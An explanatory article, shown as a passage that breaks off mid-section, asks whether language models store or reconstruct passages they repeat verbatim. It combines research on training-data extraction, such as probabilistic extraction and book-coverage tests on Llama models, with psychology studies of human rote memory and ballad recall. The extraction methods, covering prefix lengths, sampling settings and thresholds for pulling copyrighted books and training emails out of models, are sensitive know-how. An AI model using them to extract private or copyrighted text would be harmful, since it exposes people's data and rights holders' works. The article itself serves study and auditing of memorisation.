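# Is verbatim recall in language models stored or reconstructed?

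## How a language model comes to repeat a text word for word

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers fit it to a very large body of writing, the training text, by adjusting billions of numbers called weights, which determine its output. Most of that output appears nowhere in the training text, but a model occasionally reproduces a long passage of its training text word for word without having the passage in the prompt (the text the user supplies). This is called verbatim recall, and it has two competing explanations. The first is that the weights store the passage as a sequence, which the model reads out. The second is that the model rebuilds the passage each time from general knowledge of language and a few specifics about that text.

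Language models repeat very different kinds of text word for word. The Apache licence, a standard notice at the head of open-source software files, occurs thousands of times in text from the web. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave four models of different sizes about 25 words of it, and all four output the next 25 or so exactly. They also show a price list that climbs from $165 to $260, and GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, correctly continued it in ten-dollar steps up to $380. Given the opening of the novel *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as far as "perfectly normal", most models with around seven billion weights add "thank you very much", according to researchers at the Stanford AI Lab. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025)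 found that Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B continues almost verbatim through the whole book.

The price list did not have to be stored, because any system that can count in tens will produce it, and the list came from a different collection than GPT-2 XL's training text. The Dursleys' address in the novel, number four, Privet Drive, can't be worked out from English grammar, so training must have left something specific to that text in the weights, in whatever form. The licence is an intermediate case, because its legal phrases are stock phrases but their exact order is arbitrary, and they appeared thousands of times in the training text. Even so, Carlini and colleagues found one version with 5,526 copies that their largest model got wrong. The words were right as far as the output ran, but the model added an extra comment mark (the slashes that tell a computer to ignore a line). Either an imperfect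 stored copy or a reconstruction could produce that error.

### How the model picks the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama 1's vocabulary, for example, has 32,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After producing the first thirty words of a licence, the model therefore has those words as input when it computes the probabilities for what follows.

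The decoding scheme is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step. Research on recall often uses k = 40.

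Training sets a model's weights through a great many small changes called gradient updates. For each update, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises those probabilities. A passage affects the weights only through these small shifts, which updates from other text can reinforce or undo, and no step copies the passage into a file.

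Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and is roughly the number of plausible tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained a model with eight billion weights on book excerpts, repeating each a controlled number of times. The model's perplexity was about 16 on excerpts that appeared once in training and 1.01 on excerpts that appeared 128 times.

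Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the current word can find an earlier occurrence of the same word and bring forward what followed it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the numbers at each position separately, using large tables of weights. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits. None of these parts is set aside for storing text, so if a passage is in the weights, it shares them with everything else the model does.

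### Testing for recall

Researchers usually test for verbatim recall by giving a model the start of a passage from its training text, called the prefix, and checking whether it produces the rest. Getting a passage out of a model this way is called extraction. A passage is k-extractable if the model, given k tokens of it, outputs the next k exactly under greedy decoding. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) set k at 32 in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. Carlini and colleagues varied the length of the prefix and always asked for the next 50 tokens.

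Under greedy decoding, a model either reproduces a passage or doesn't, and a single token can determine the result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage for which a model got the first 36 tokens of the continuation right. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the passage. If it had chosen the second-ranked token, every later token would have been correct. Under top-40 sampling, the same model produces the full 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

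Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which asks how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with the correct text so far as input:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

One run of the model over the passage gives all fifty numbers, so finding P requires no sampling. The chance of seeing the continuation at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With P at 16.2%, the chance is about 90% in thirteen tries.

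The product falls steeply as the model becomes less certain:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average tries to get it once | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.61 | fewer than 2 | 1.01 |
| 0.90 | about 0.005 | about 190 | 1.11 |
| 0.87 | about 0.001 | about 1,000 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 10 |

To repeat a passage word for word, a language model must give the right word a probability close to 1 at almost every step. A model that gives the right word a one-in-ten chance at each step does well by the standards of ordinary prediction, but it has almost no chance of reproducing a long passage. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token continuation as extracted when the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly, which works out to a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

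However, near-certainty can have sources other than the passage itself, as the price list shows. Hayes and colleagues tested how often this happens by comparing emails from a model's training text with emails that were not in that text. With 500,000 tries per passage and a required 90% chance of success, they could extract 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others. Chance matches are therefore rare, at least in ordinary email, but they can still mislead in a single case. The Stanford AI Lab researchers found a list of medical abbreviations that occurs once in one model's training text and that the model completes exactly. A copy of the model saved before training had reached the list completed it too.

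A more careful test compares the model with a control model trained almost identically but without the passage. If the model reproduces the passage and the control does not, this is called counterfactual memorization. Measuring it takes far more computation because it requires training a second model, and most published figures are extraction rates measured without a control.

The strict test also misses some passages that a model can reproduce exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces word for word about one time in seven, though its greedy output is only near-verbatim (the same but for small differences). Small numerical differences between computers can also change the result. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training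 Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-ran sequences that earlier work had listed as 32-extractable, and 10 to 20% of them failed, mostly over a few tokens.

### The Pile and Pythia

Researchers can confirm that a model repeats its training text only if they know what that text was. Commercial developers seldom publish theirs, so much of the evidence comes from a few open projects, above all those of the research group EleutherAI. Its text collection, the Pile, holds 825 gibibytes of mostly English writing from 22 sources, including books, scientific papers, court opinions, computer code, emails and web pages (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). Gao and colleagues chose to repeat the sources they rated highly, so one pass over the Pile covers Wikipedia three times. Other text, such as licences and web-page boilerplate, recurs without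 being deliberately repeated.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with one model of each size trained on the full collection and another on a version with near-duplicates removed. The smallest have 6 layers of 8 attention heads, and the largest have 36 layers of 40 heads. Within each version, all the models trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, and EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each model during training. A researcher can therefore count how often a passage occurs, find the point at which a model trained on it, and compare the model before and after. The Stanford test of the medical list depended on this. The drawback is that the models trained on relatively little text. Llama 3, already an older model, trained on 15 trillion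 tokens, fifty times as many.

### What makes extraction more likely

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found three factors that correlate with extraction in the GPT-Neo models, an earlier EleutherAI family also trained on the Pile. They deliberately oversampled passages with many copies, so their percentages don't describe the Pile as a whole.

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. To see whether larger models were simply better at guessing, they ran the same test on GPT-2, which had other training text. It completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.
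- **Number of duplicates.** The share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training text.
- **Length of prefix.** With 50 tokens of prefix, the six-billion-weight model completed 33% of the passages. With 450 tokens it completed 65%.

Later work still treats all three as established (for example, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026) but has qualified each of them.

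The effect of size has held up best. In Pythia, larger models mostly add to what smaller ones recall. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues found that the 12-billion-weight model had memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-weight model had, and that these made up only 19.7% of what the larger model had memorized. Size predicts recall poorly across model families, however. Carlini and colleagues found that a 66-billion-weight model from Meta's OPT family recalled less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's training text overlapped with the Pile but had been stripped of duplicates.

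Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of duplicates in a controlled experiment, *Hubble*. They inserted passages into training text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256, and trained control models without the insertions. Recall depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the whole training text. A model that read 500 billion tokens recalled less than one that read 100 billion with the same number of copies. Passages inserted only in the first quarter of training could no longer be recalled by the end, while those inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. Eichin and colleagues offer an explanation from Pythia, where updates from other text tended to move the weights away from the values needed to recall much-copied sequences. Further copies may correct this drift, which did not affect sequences that the models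 recalled after only a few copies.

Of the three factors, prefix length has the least simple effect. When Xu and colleagues gave their eight-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of excerpts repeated 128 times in its training data, it output the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of them. In smaller models, a longer prefix from the start of the excerpt reduced recall. When the prefix began further in, recall dropped sharply and extra length helped. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also reports that recall is strongest near the start of repeated excerpts. On ordinary web text, the older finding that longer prefixes help still holds. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues tested three newer models and found that going from 32 to 128 tokens made the exact continuation more probable in all of them. Placing unrelated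 documents before the prefix mainly changed the borderline cases. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues always placed an excerpt at the same position in the model's input during training, which ties its opening words to that position.

Verbatim recall correlates with model size, the number of copies in the training data, and prefix length, but none of these correlations settles whether the text is stored or reconstructed. A larger model has more room to store text and also predicts text better. More copies could strengthen either a stored sequence or a few cues for reconstructing it. A longer prefix could help the model locate a stored sequence more exactly or give it more information for reconstructing one.

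### The two answers

The storage view is that the weights hold the sequence in encoded form and generation reads it out. Cooper and colleagues take this position in their study of books, arguing that if a model can output a long and distinctive passage, the passage must be in the model. The reconstruction view is that the model rebuilds the passage token by token, mostly using abilities it applies to all text. Training on the passage narrows which words can come next, and the model's general ability to predict text selects among them. The Stanford AI Lab researchers suggest that a model may hold information about only some of the tokens and fill in the others.

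Neither the storage view nor the reconstruction view assumes that the model contains a text file, and both accept that a model never trained on *Harry Potter* would not recite it. They disagree about how much of the information in the weights used to recite a passage is specific to that passage, and whether that part can be separated from the rest. The answer may differ from passage to passage, and some researchers sort memorized passages into three kinds.

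If the weights hold a novel as a separable sequence, a developer who must remove it may be able to find and delete it without harming the model's other abilities. If the model rebuilds the novel, deletion may block only one of several ways to produce the text, or it may damage the general abilities that the rebuilding uses. In copyright law, a model that contains a copy of a book may itself be an infringing copy, and Cooper and colleagues point out that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. A model that holds only part of the wording is harder to classify, although a judge might not care about the difference if both models can reproduce the book. Removing duplicates from the training text should prevent most recall of stored passages, but it would not stop the model from completing the medical list, which it could do without having seen the list. When a model gives the published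 answer to a test question word for word, the developer needs to know whether it repeated the answer or worked it out.

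## How people recall long texts word for word

Long before anyone trained a language model, psychologists disagreed about how some people can recite a psalm, a song or even an epic from memory. On the rote account, reciters remember the wording itself as a chain of phrases, each of which brings up the next. On the reconstruction account, they remember the text's meaning and form, and find words that fit them. Experiments on people show which observations would tell the two accounts apart, and researchers can make most of the same observations on a model. The experiments can't settle which account is right for a model, though, because human memory and a transformer's weights work differently.

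### Rote recall

The psychologist David Rubin found early evidence for the rote account. *Very long-term memory for prose and verse* (1977) reports how well undergraduates recalled five passages they had learned while growing up in America, such as the 23rd Psalm and "The Star-Spangled Banner". The students remembered only part of each text, but they had that part exactly right. Rubin saw no sign that they had invented words to fill the gaps, as people often do with a passage they have just learned in a laboratory. Their recall also tended to start and stop where a speaker would pause for breath. Rubin concluded that people remember the wording in units about as long as the stretch between two such pauses, and that recalling one unit brings back the next. Oliver and Ericsson, who studied how actors remember their parts, compare this process to reciting the alphabet, where each letter seems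 to follow automatically from the one before.

Such a chain explains why the students recalled the openings of the texts much better than the rest. If each link works nine times in ten, a speaker reaches the tenth unit 39% of the time and the twentieth 14%. A prompt further along should restart the chain after a break. When Rubin gave the students the small grammatical words of a passage, the first letters of its words or its music, they recalled more, and the advantage of the opening shrank. But these prompts also constrain the wording. A first letter rules out most words, and a tune limits the number of syllables, so the reconstruction account predicts the same improvement. Rubin also did not control how the students had learned the texts, or how often and how long ago they had practised them.

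Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which has 10,565 lines and more than 60,000 words, may be the longest text on which a reciter has been tested under controlled conditions. John Basinger, an American with a background in the theatre, began memorising it in 1993, at the age of 58. He studied for about an hour a day, often seven lines at a time, and estimated that it took him 3,000 to 4,000 hours in total. In December 2001 he recited all twelve books over three days.

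Seamon, Punjabi and Busch (2010), in *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, tested Basinger when he was 74, without telling him in advance what the test would be. They read him two lines and asked for the next ten, using 24 cues, one from the opening and one from around the middle of each book. They gave the cues from the odd-numbered books in order and told him where each came from, but mixed up the order of those from the even-numbered books and didn't tell him where they came from.

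Basinger got 88% of the words right. He did about as well on the mixed cues as on the ordered ones, and most cues from the middle of a book worked nearly as well as those from the opening. The exceptions were the middle passages of Book VII, where he recalled 42% of the words, and Book XI, where he recalled 24%. Asked later which books he found difficult, he named XI and XII, which he had practised least, and VII, which he found the hardest to perform.

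For every ten lines, or about 87 words, he left out 5.25 words on average and altered or added 1.42. Reading out a stored text with pieces missing should produce this pattern of many omissions and few changes, but most of the omissions came from two books he could hardly recall. Without those books, the omissions fall to 1.73, close to the number of altered and added words. In a filmed performance that he had rehearsed, he left out 1.0 words and altered or added 1.1.

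Omission is a weak sign of rote recall. A speaker who reconstructs a text may also fall silent when no suitable word comes to mind, and an omission doesn't prove that the words are gone from memory, since people relearn a forgotten list faster than a new one. The low rate of altered words is better evidence of rote recall. *Paradise Lost* doesn't rhyme, and its metre allows many ways of saying the same thing, so someone who worked only from the sense and the rhythm would surely have changed more than one or two words in 87.

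Basinger said that after repeating the poem many times, he began to listen to the words and understand them. Seamon and colleagues think it would be a mistake to call his achievement brute-force memorisation. They compare it to the way actors learn a part by working out why a character would use exactly those words. Understanding the poem could have helped Basinger retrieve stored wording, or it could have limited the possible wordings as he reconstructed the text. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

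### Reconstruction from meaning

The reconstruction account goes back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In *Remembering* (1932), he reported asking people to read and retell "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that they found strange. Their versions were shorter than the original, dropped many of the odd details and made others more conventional. Bartlett proposed that people remember using a schema, their organised knowledge of how things of a certain kind usually go. In his theory, they use the schema to build a likely version of what they read, so their errors bring the story closer to what they expect.

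Bartlett's theory of memory implies that people should recall a text accurately when it fits their schemas. He tested this with a newspaper report of a cricket match. Most of his participants followed the sport closely, and each retold the version that the previous person had written. To his surprise, they made almost every possible error. A likely reason is that knowledge of cricket narrows down the possible events in a match but leaves many ways to describe them. Exact recall must therefore need more than a schema for meaning, which preserves the gist at best.

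Bartlett thought that only some recall was reconstruction. According to Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), he compared the memory of Swazi herders with that of Westerners and suggested that people without writing prefer rote memory, by which he meant going through the material in order. Cole and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically followed up his ideas.

Research on epic singers, by contrast, found evidence of reconstruction. In the 1930s the American classicist Milman Parry and his student Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them unable to read, who performed epics thousands of lines long. The singers said they repeated a song word for word, but recordings of the same song differed. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Lord concluded that singers recompose an epic each time they perform it, using a stock of formulas (ready-made phrases that fit a certain place in the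 line) and standard scenes, such as the arming of a hero or the gathering of an army. This lets them lengthen or shorten a story at will, as Rubin explains in the encyclopedia entry *Oral Traditions*. The anthropologist Jack Goody, in *Memory in Oral Tradition* (1998), likewise treats every performance in an oral culture as partly creative, and adds that listeners often have no use for word-for-word repetition.

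The psychologist Ian Hunter concluded from such cases that lengthy verbatim recall arises as an adaptation to written text and does not occur where text is unknown (quoted in *Bede, monastic grammatica and reminiscence*, 1992, a chapter on memory in the Middle Ages). He defined it as recalling at least 50 words in a row without error, and did not count close paraphrase. In his view, people who read assume too easily that those who don't must have kept their sagas and ballads word for word in memory.

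Two oral traditions may be counterexamples to Hunter's claim. *Knowledge and Power in Oral Cultures* mentions that some Māori can recite a genealogy covering 800 years. That is a lot to recall in order, but a genealogy can be correct even if the words around the names vary. Vedic recitation in India is a stronger case. Priests have passed on the hymns of the Rigveda by mouth for roughly three thousand years, and their training includes reciting the words in rearranged orders, which helps expose mistakes. Scholars disagree about how much writing helped to fix the wording of the hymns. If the early reciters managed without writing, Hunter's claim is wrong.

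Even if Hunter overstated his case, a speaker who wants to repeat a long text exactly needs some way to detect small changes. Parry and Lord's singers had none and sincerely believed they sang the same words each time. Basinger could check himself against the printed poem for nine years. Every gradient update in a language model's training includes a similar check against the actual text.

### Songs and ballads

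Verse is harder to explain than stories, because people who have never seen the text in writing can keep its wording stable for generations. *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories* (Rubin, 2009) discusses the children's counting-out rhyme that begins "Eenie, meenie, miney, mo". Rubin and his colleagues found 82 versions going back to the 1880s. Every sound in the first line belongs to some pattern of rhyme, alliteration or repetition, so no part of it can change alone. When the line does change, it changes as a whole, as in "Eena meena mina mo". Elsewhere in the rhyme, small unstressed words vary freely. For example, "when" replaces "if", or "his" replaces "the".

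Older versions of "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe" had a racial slur in place of "tiger". As the slur fell out of use, children tried many replacements, mostly two-syllable words, including "beggar", "lion" and "rooster". "Tiger" became standard, and Rubin points out that it also alliterates with "toe". He concludes that people who use a rhyme pass on wording that fits its form rather than memorising the exact words by rote. Langston goes further in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 10*, saying that a person who knew the gist and the rules would hardly need to memorise such rhymes. The notes include Rubin's comparison of the 24 most popular and 24 least popular English counting-out rhymes. In the popular rhymes, 83% of lines had four beats and 79% had end rhyme, compared with 60% and 63% in the others.

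However, stability alone can't prove that people are following rules. Rubin and his colleagues also collected 63 versions of a Romanian counting-out rhyme, and 49 of them were the same. Rote learning would explain those 49 at least as well as rules would. The evidence for reconstruction comes from the other 14, which all kept the first two lines but replaced one or both of the last two with something that still worked as an ending.

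Songs that people learned from recordings raise the same difficulty. Hyman and Rubin (1990), in *Memorabeatlia*, gave 76 undergraduates the titles and first lines of Beatles songs and asked for the rest. The students recalled only 21% of the lines, but with very few errors, and those errors rarely broke the rhythm, rhyme or theme of the song. They were more likely to remember lines that recur in a song or first appear early in it. To check whether the students had misheard the lyrics, Hyman and Rubin had 14 others write down a song as they listened. This second group made fewer errors, and different ones, so most of the errors in recall probably arose later.

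Hyman and Rubin argue that the constraints of the songs, acting together, can account for the students' nearly exact recall. But the students made few errors and left out many lines, which is almost the pattern that Rubin found in 1977 and explained with a chain of stored wording. The pattern fits both accounts. The errors somewhat favour reconstruction, but there were not many of them, and Hyman and Rubin could not control how often the students had heard the songs.

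An experiment that changes the text itself is more informative. Wallace and Rubin (1988) ran one in *The Wreck of the Old 97*, using the American ballad of the same name about a mail train that left the tracks in Virginia in 1903. They first studied five traditional singers in North Carolina, who each sang the ballad twice about six months apart. No two performances were the same. The singers changed words and added or dropped verses, but mostly kept the rhymes, the number of beats in a line and the order of events. Each singer's two versions resembled each other more than they resembled anyone else's, so the singers must have remembered details of their own versions as well as the general rules of ballads.

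Wallace and Rubin then played the ballad ten times to 27 undergraduates who had never heard it, waited ten minutes and asked them to recall it as exactly as they could. Another 27 heard a version with 24 words changed so that they no longer rhymed or alliterated with other words. For example, "mighty rough road" became "mighty tough road". Recall of the whole ballad fell only slightly, from 60% to 55%, but recall of the 24 words fell from 51% to 24%.

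Nine of the students who heard "saying Steve" recalled it correctly, but none of those who heard "telling Steve" did. Thirteen of them left it out, and two wrote "saying Steve", which they had never heard. Nobody recalled "mighty tough road" either, and one student restored "mighty rough road". Students who could only play back what they had heard could not have produced the original wording. But there were only three restorations, and "saying" is an obvious alternative to "telling", so they may have been lucky guesses. The fall in recall is the more solid finding. It shows that poetic links help people remember particular words, though the links might do this by making the words easier to store.

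Moore (1999), in *The Effects of Multiple Schematic Constraints on the Recall of Limericks*, applied the same idea to more material. Twenty students studied 50 limericks for twenty minutes and then filled in one missing word in each. Ten of the limericks kept the original word. In the other 40, Moore had replaced it with one that broke the rhyme, the rhythm, the meaning or all three.

| What the replaced word broke | Words recalled correctly, out of 10 | Share of wrong answers that fitted the limerick |
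|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 4.05 | 50% |
| Meaning | 3.55 | 59% |
| Rhyme | 2.70 | 61% |

The students recalled the original words significantly better than any of the replacements. Breaking the rhyme hurt recall the most, and breaking everything at once was not significantly worse. In the rhyme and meaning conditions, over half of the wrong answers were words that suited the limerick's form and sense.

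Moore recognized that the students might have been guessing from the rest of the limerick, which they had in front of them. If so, they would almost never have given a word that didn't fit. Yet they recalled about three or four such words in ten, so they must have remembered those words individually. Moore's experiment is therefore evidence for both kinds of memory. The students had stored some words, and when they couldn't remember a word, they filled the gap with one that the form allowed.

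### How constraints combine

Rubin and Wallace (1989) showed in *Rhyme and Reason* that rhyme and meaning can together determine a word without help from memory, even when each alone leaves many possibilities. They asked Duke undergraduates for a word that rhymed with a given sound, a word from a given category, or a word that met both conditions. Few people said "steel" when asked for a building material or for a rhyme with "eel", but everyone said it when asked for a building material that rhymes with "eel".

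Across 110 words, students gave the target word 19% of the time from the rhyme alone, 14% from the category alone, and 97% from both cues together. If each cue had its own separate chance of bringing the word to mind, the two together could not have done better than about 33%.

The explanation is that the two cues cut down the number of possible answers. Among 50 responses, a rhyme cue produced about 11 different words on average and a category cue about 12. The combined cue produced 1.3. A small example shows why. Suppose a speaker knows 2,000 words, and at some point in a song 20 of them fit the meaning and 20 fit the rhyme. The right word fits both. If sound and meaning are unrelated, one word in a hundred rhymes by chance, so the number of rivals that satisfy both constraints is about

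2,000 × (20 ÷ 2,000) × (20 ÷ 2,000) = 0.2

Meaning or rhyme alone leaves the speaker with a one-in-twenty guess. Together they leave only the right word about five times out of six. If the word must also fit the metre, and half of all words do, the expected number of wrong words that still fit drops to 0.1. But if 400 words fit the meaning, as they might in loose prose, the same rhyme leaves four wrong words, so the two constraints no longer identify the right one.

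Rubin and Wallace confirmed that the number of words that fit both cues matters more than the strength of each cue. For the words ghost, steel and year, the rhyme alone prompted the right word 6% of the time and the category alone hardly ever did, but the two together always did. For cat, dog and sad, the single cues were much stronger, at 29% and 25%, but the two together worked only 74% of the time. A four-footed animal that rhymes with "spat", for example, could also be a rat. If recall depended only on the strength of the separate cues, and stronger cues never reduced it, the second group of words could not have been recalled less often than the first when both cues were given.

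This also explains why rhyme had looked unimportant in laboratory studies of memory, although people everywhere use it to remember things. Rubin and Wallace point out that experimenters usually took care to stop rhyme and meaning from narrowing the choice of words together, which removed what makes rhyme useful. In traditional ballads, the two do work together, along with other constraints. In *Characteristics and Constraints in Ballads and Their Effects on Memory*, Wallace and Rubin (1991) examined four sets of ballads from North Carolina and found constraints on verse length, rhyme, metre, imagery and the fit between words and music. They argue that these together limit word choice enough to keep a ballad stable.

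A stable text can still change in its wording. Rubin and Wallace mention a ballad in which a woman rides a dappled bay, where "bay" must rhyme with "day". Over many tellings, "bay" may turn into "gray" and back again, but never into "quarter horse". A singer who relies on the constraints alone has no way to choose between "bay" and "gray".

### What knowledge of a genre can supply

If people reconstruct verse, they should remember a new ballad better once they know how ballads work. Rubin, Wallace and Houston (1993) tested this in *The Beginnings of Expertise for Ballads* with 14 students who had no experience of ballads. Each week for five weeks, the students heard a new ballad once and wrote down what they could remember, then heard it four more times and tried again. Half of them learned the ballads in reverse order, so an easier ballad could not explain a difference between the first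 and last weeks.

After a single hearing, the students recalled 25% of the non-rhyming words in the first ballad and 38% in the fifth. Their recall of rhyming words doubled from 24% to 48%. They also set out their answers in lines much more often. The study had no comparison group that spent the five weeks learning something else, so some of the gain could reflect practice with the task. But general practice would not explain why recall of rhyming words improved more, which suggests the students had learned to use the ballad form.

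The students had learned enough about the ballads to write in their style. When given twenty minutes to compose a ballad, 13 of the 14 produced one, and these were about two-thirds as long as those they had heard. Rubin and colleagues had listed 30 regular features of the five ballads, such as the death of a main character, concrete nouns and lines that begin with "and". The students' ballads had 62% of these features on average, but the students could name only 27% when asked for the rules of a ballad. The rules they followed had almost no relation to the rules they stated. They also had not pieced their ballads together from the ones they knew. In the two examples that Rubin and colleagues checked in detail, no sequence of more than three words came from a learned ballad, and nearly all the shorter matches were common phrases.

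A further test gives an idea of how much of the wording the constraints can supply by themselves. The students filled in the missing words in printed ballads that had every fifth word removed. In two ballads they had not studied, they got 43% and 53% of the words exactly right. Students with no ballad training got 37% and 49%, which was not significantly different, but the trained students were significantly better at choosing words with the right number of syllables. In a version of a ballad they had learned weeks before, the trained students got 71% of the words exactly right, against 44% for the untrained students.

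People who could see four-fifths of a text and knew its genre could work out about half of the missing words. That is good guessing, but far short of verbatim recall. At a 53% success rate for each word, the chance of getting 50 in a row is less than one in ten trillion. Even the 97% that Rubin and Wallace measured for rhyme and meaning together would give 50 correct words only about a quarter of the time, and only 4% of the words in these ballads were rhyming words at the ends of lines. Filling in missing words in a printed ballad is only roughly comparable to singing one, since a singer also has the tune and memories of earlier performances. But to explain long exact recall, a reconstruction account has to allow that people remember many details of the particular text. Some theories of memory do this by proposing that people store fragments and use them to rebuild the text.

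### The running start

Many people who know a song well can't recall the middle of it until they have sung the part before. Rubin calls this the need for a running start. A singer asked for the rhyme scheme or the events of a later verse has to recite from the beginning to find out. Some of the singers in North Carolina had to hum or play a stanza before they could remember its words.

Reaction-time experiments point to the same kind of sequential search. In *Mental Scanning in Auditory Imagery for Songs* (1988), people saw a word from a familiar song, then a second word, and had to decide whether the second was also from that song. They took longer when more beats separated the two words. Under some conditions they also took longer when the first word came later in the song, as if they were running through the song from the beginning.

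Rubin explains the running start by the constraints that build up as a song goes on. By the time a singer reaches the last word of a verse, the story, the tune, the beat and the earlier rhyme all limit what that word can be. He suggests that this can reduce the load on memory to zero, although the missing-word results make that implausible for most words. A question about the middle of a song, such as what the hero does next, supplies only one of these cues, the story.

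The rote account explains it just as easily. In a chain, each phrase cues the next, so a speaker who lacks the preceding phrase has nothing to prompt the one that follows. Most people find it easier to recite the alphabet than to say at once which letter comes before R, and the alphabet has almost no meaning or grammar to rebuild it from.

The accounts differ in how much of the preceding text a speaker needs in order to continue. If the wording is stored in a chain, the last few words should be enough, provided they don't also occur elsewhere, but a speaker who is rebuilding the passage may need more to re-establish the topic, the metre and the rhyme scheme. Basinger could recite a passage from the middle of a book without starting from the beginning, even when the cues came in random order. Two lines were enough in 11 of the 24 trials, and in the others he needed an average of 3.5 more words.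 This fits a chain well, but two lines of Milton also establish the metre, the speaker and the subject, so Seamon and colleagues' cues gave too much information to rule out reconstruction. A better test would use short cues that reveal little about the passage.

### What each account predicts

Each test in the table below distinguishes storage from reconstruction only under certain conditions. For example, exact recall of altered wording is evidence of storage only if the person could not have guessed the alteration, as in Moore's limericks. A person who forgets a line can stop or leave a blank, but a language model produces a token at every step, so its lapses will usually appear as wrong words, skipped text or a switch to another passage. When applying the tests to a model, the most useful check is whether the wrong words fit the constraints of the original.

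| Test | Rote recall | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Types of error | Gaps and sudden stops, with few altered words | Altered words that keep the meaning, metre and rhyme |
| Entry in mid-text | Possible from a short, distinctive phrase just before the point of entry | Requires enough text to restore the topic and form |
| Breaking the structure of the text | Little effect if the person has learned the altered version equally well | Worse recall of the altered words, with errors that restore the pattern |
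| Exact recall of wording never met | Only by coincidence | Possible where the constraints leave a single candidate |
| Learning new texts in a familiar genre | No faster than learning other texts of the same length | Faster, especially for the words that the form constrains most |

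## The view that the passage is stored in the weights

When a model outputs a whole novel from a prompt of a few words, the rest of the text must come from somewhere other than the prompt. People who hold the storage view argue from such cases in three steps.

1. General knowledge of English does not determine the exact wording of a novel.
2. The model outputs that wording without access to the book.
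3. The information that singles out this wording must therefore be in the weights, in whatever form.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorized text must be in the model because "there is nowhere else it could be". They compare the memorized text to a black hole, which astronomers can't see but can detect from the radiation around it. They also quote the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini on Stable Diffusion, an image model that produces a near-exact copy of one photograph of a woman when given only her name. Carlini says the model must have stored the picture somewhere, because chance can't explain the match.

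Either of the first two steps can fail for a given text. The first fails for the price list that GPT-2 XL continued in steps of ten, because the pattern is easy to guess. The second fails when the user supplies the text in the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series to repeat, and then a parody about a diner that they had just written. It repeated both equally well, so its success with the monologue was not evidence of memorization.

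### Evidence from books

Cooper and colleagues' study of books meets both conditions. They tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers used for training. They drew half of the books at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, Cooper and colleagues' program takes the first 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as the prefix and calculates the probability that the model will output the other 50 exactly. It then moves ten characters forward and repeats this until it reaches the end. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, gives roughly 27,000 overlapping tests. A character counts as extracted if it falls inside at least one continuation whose probability passes their 0.1% threshold. They call the extracted share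 of a book its coverage.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4%, although that book was also in its training text. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for three models trained on Books3.

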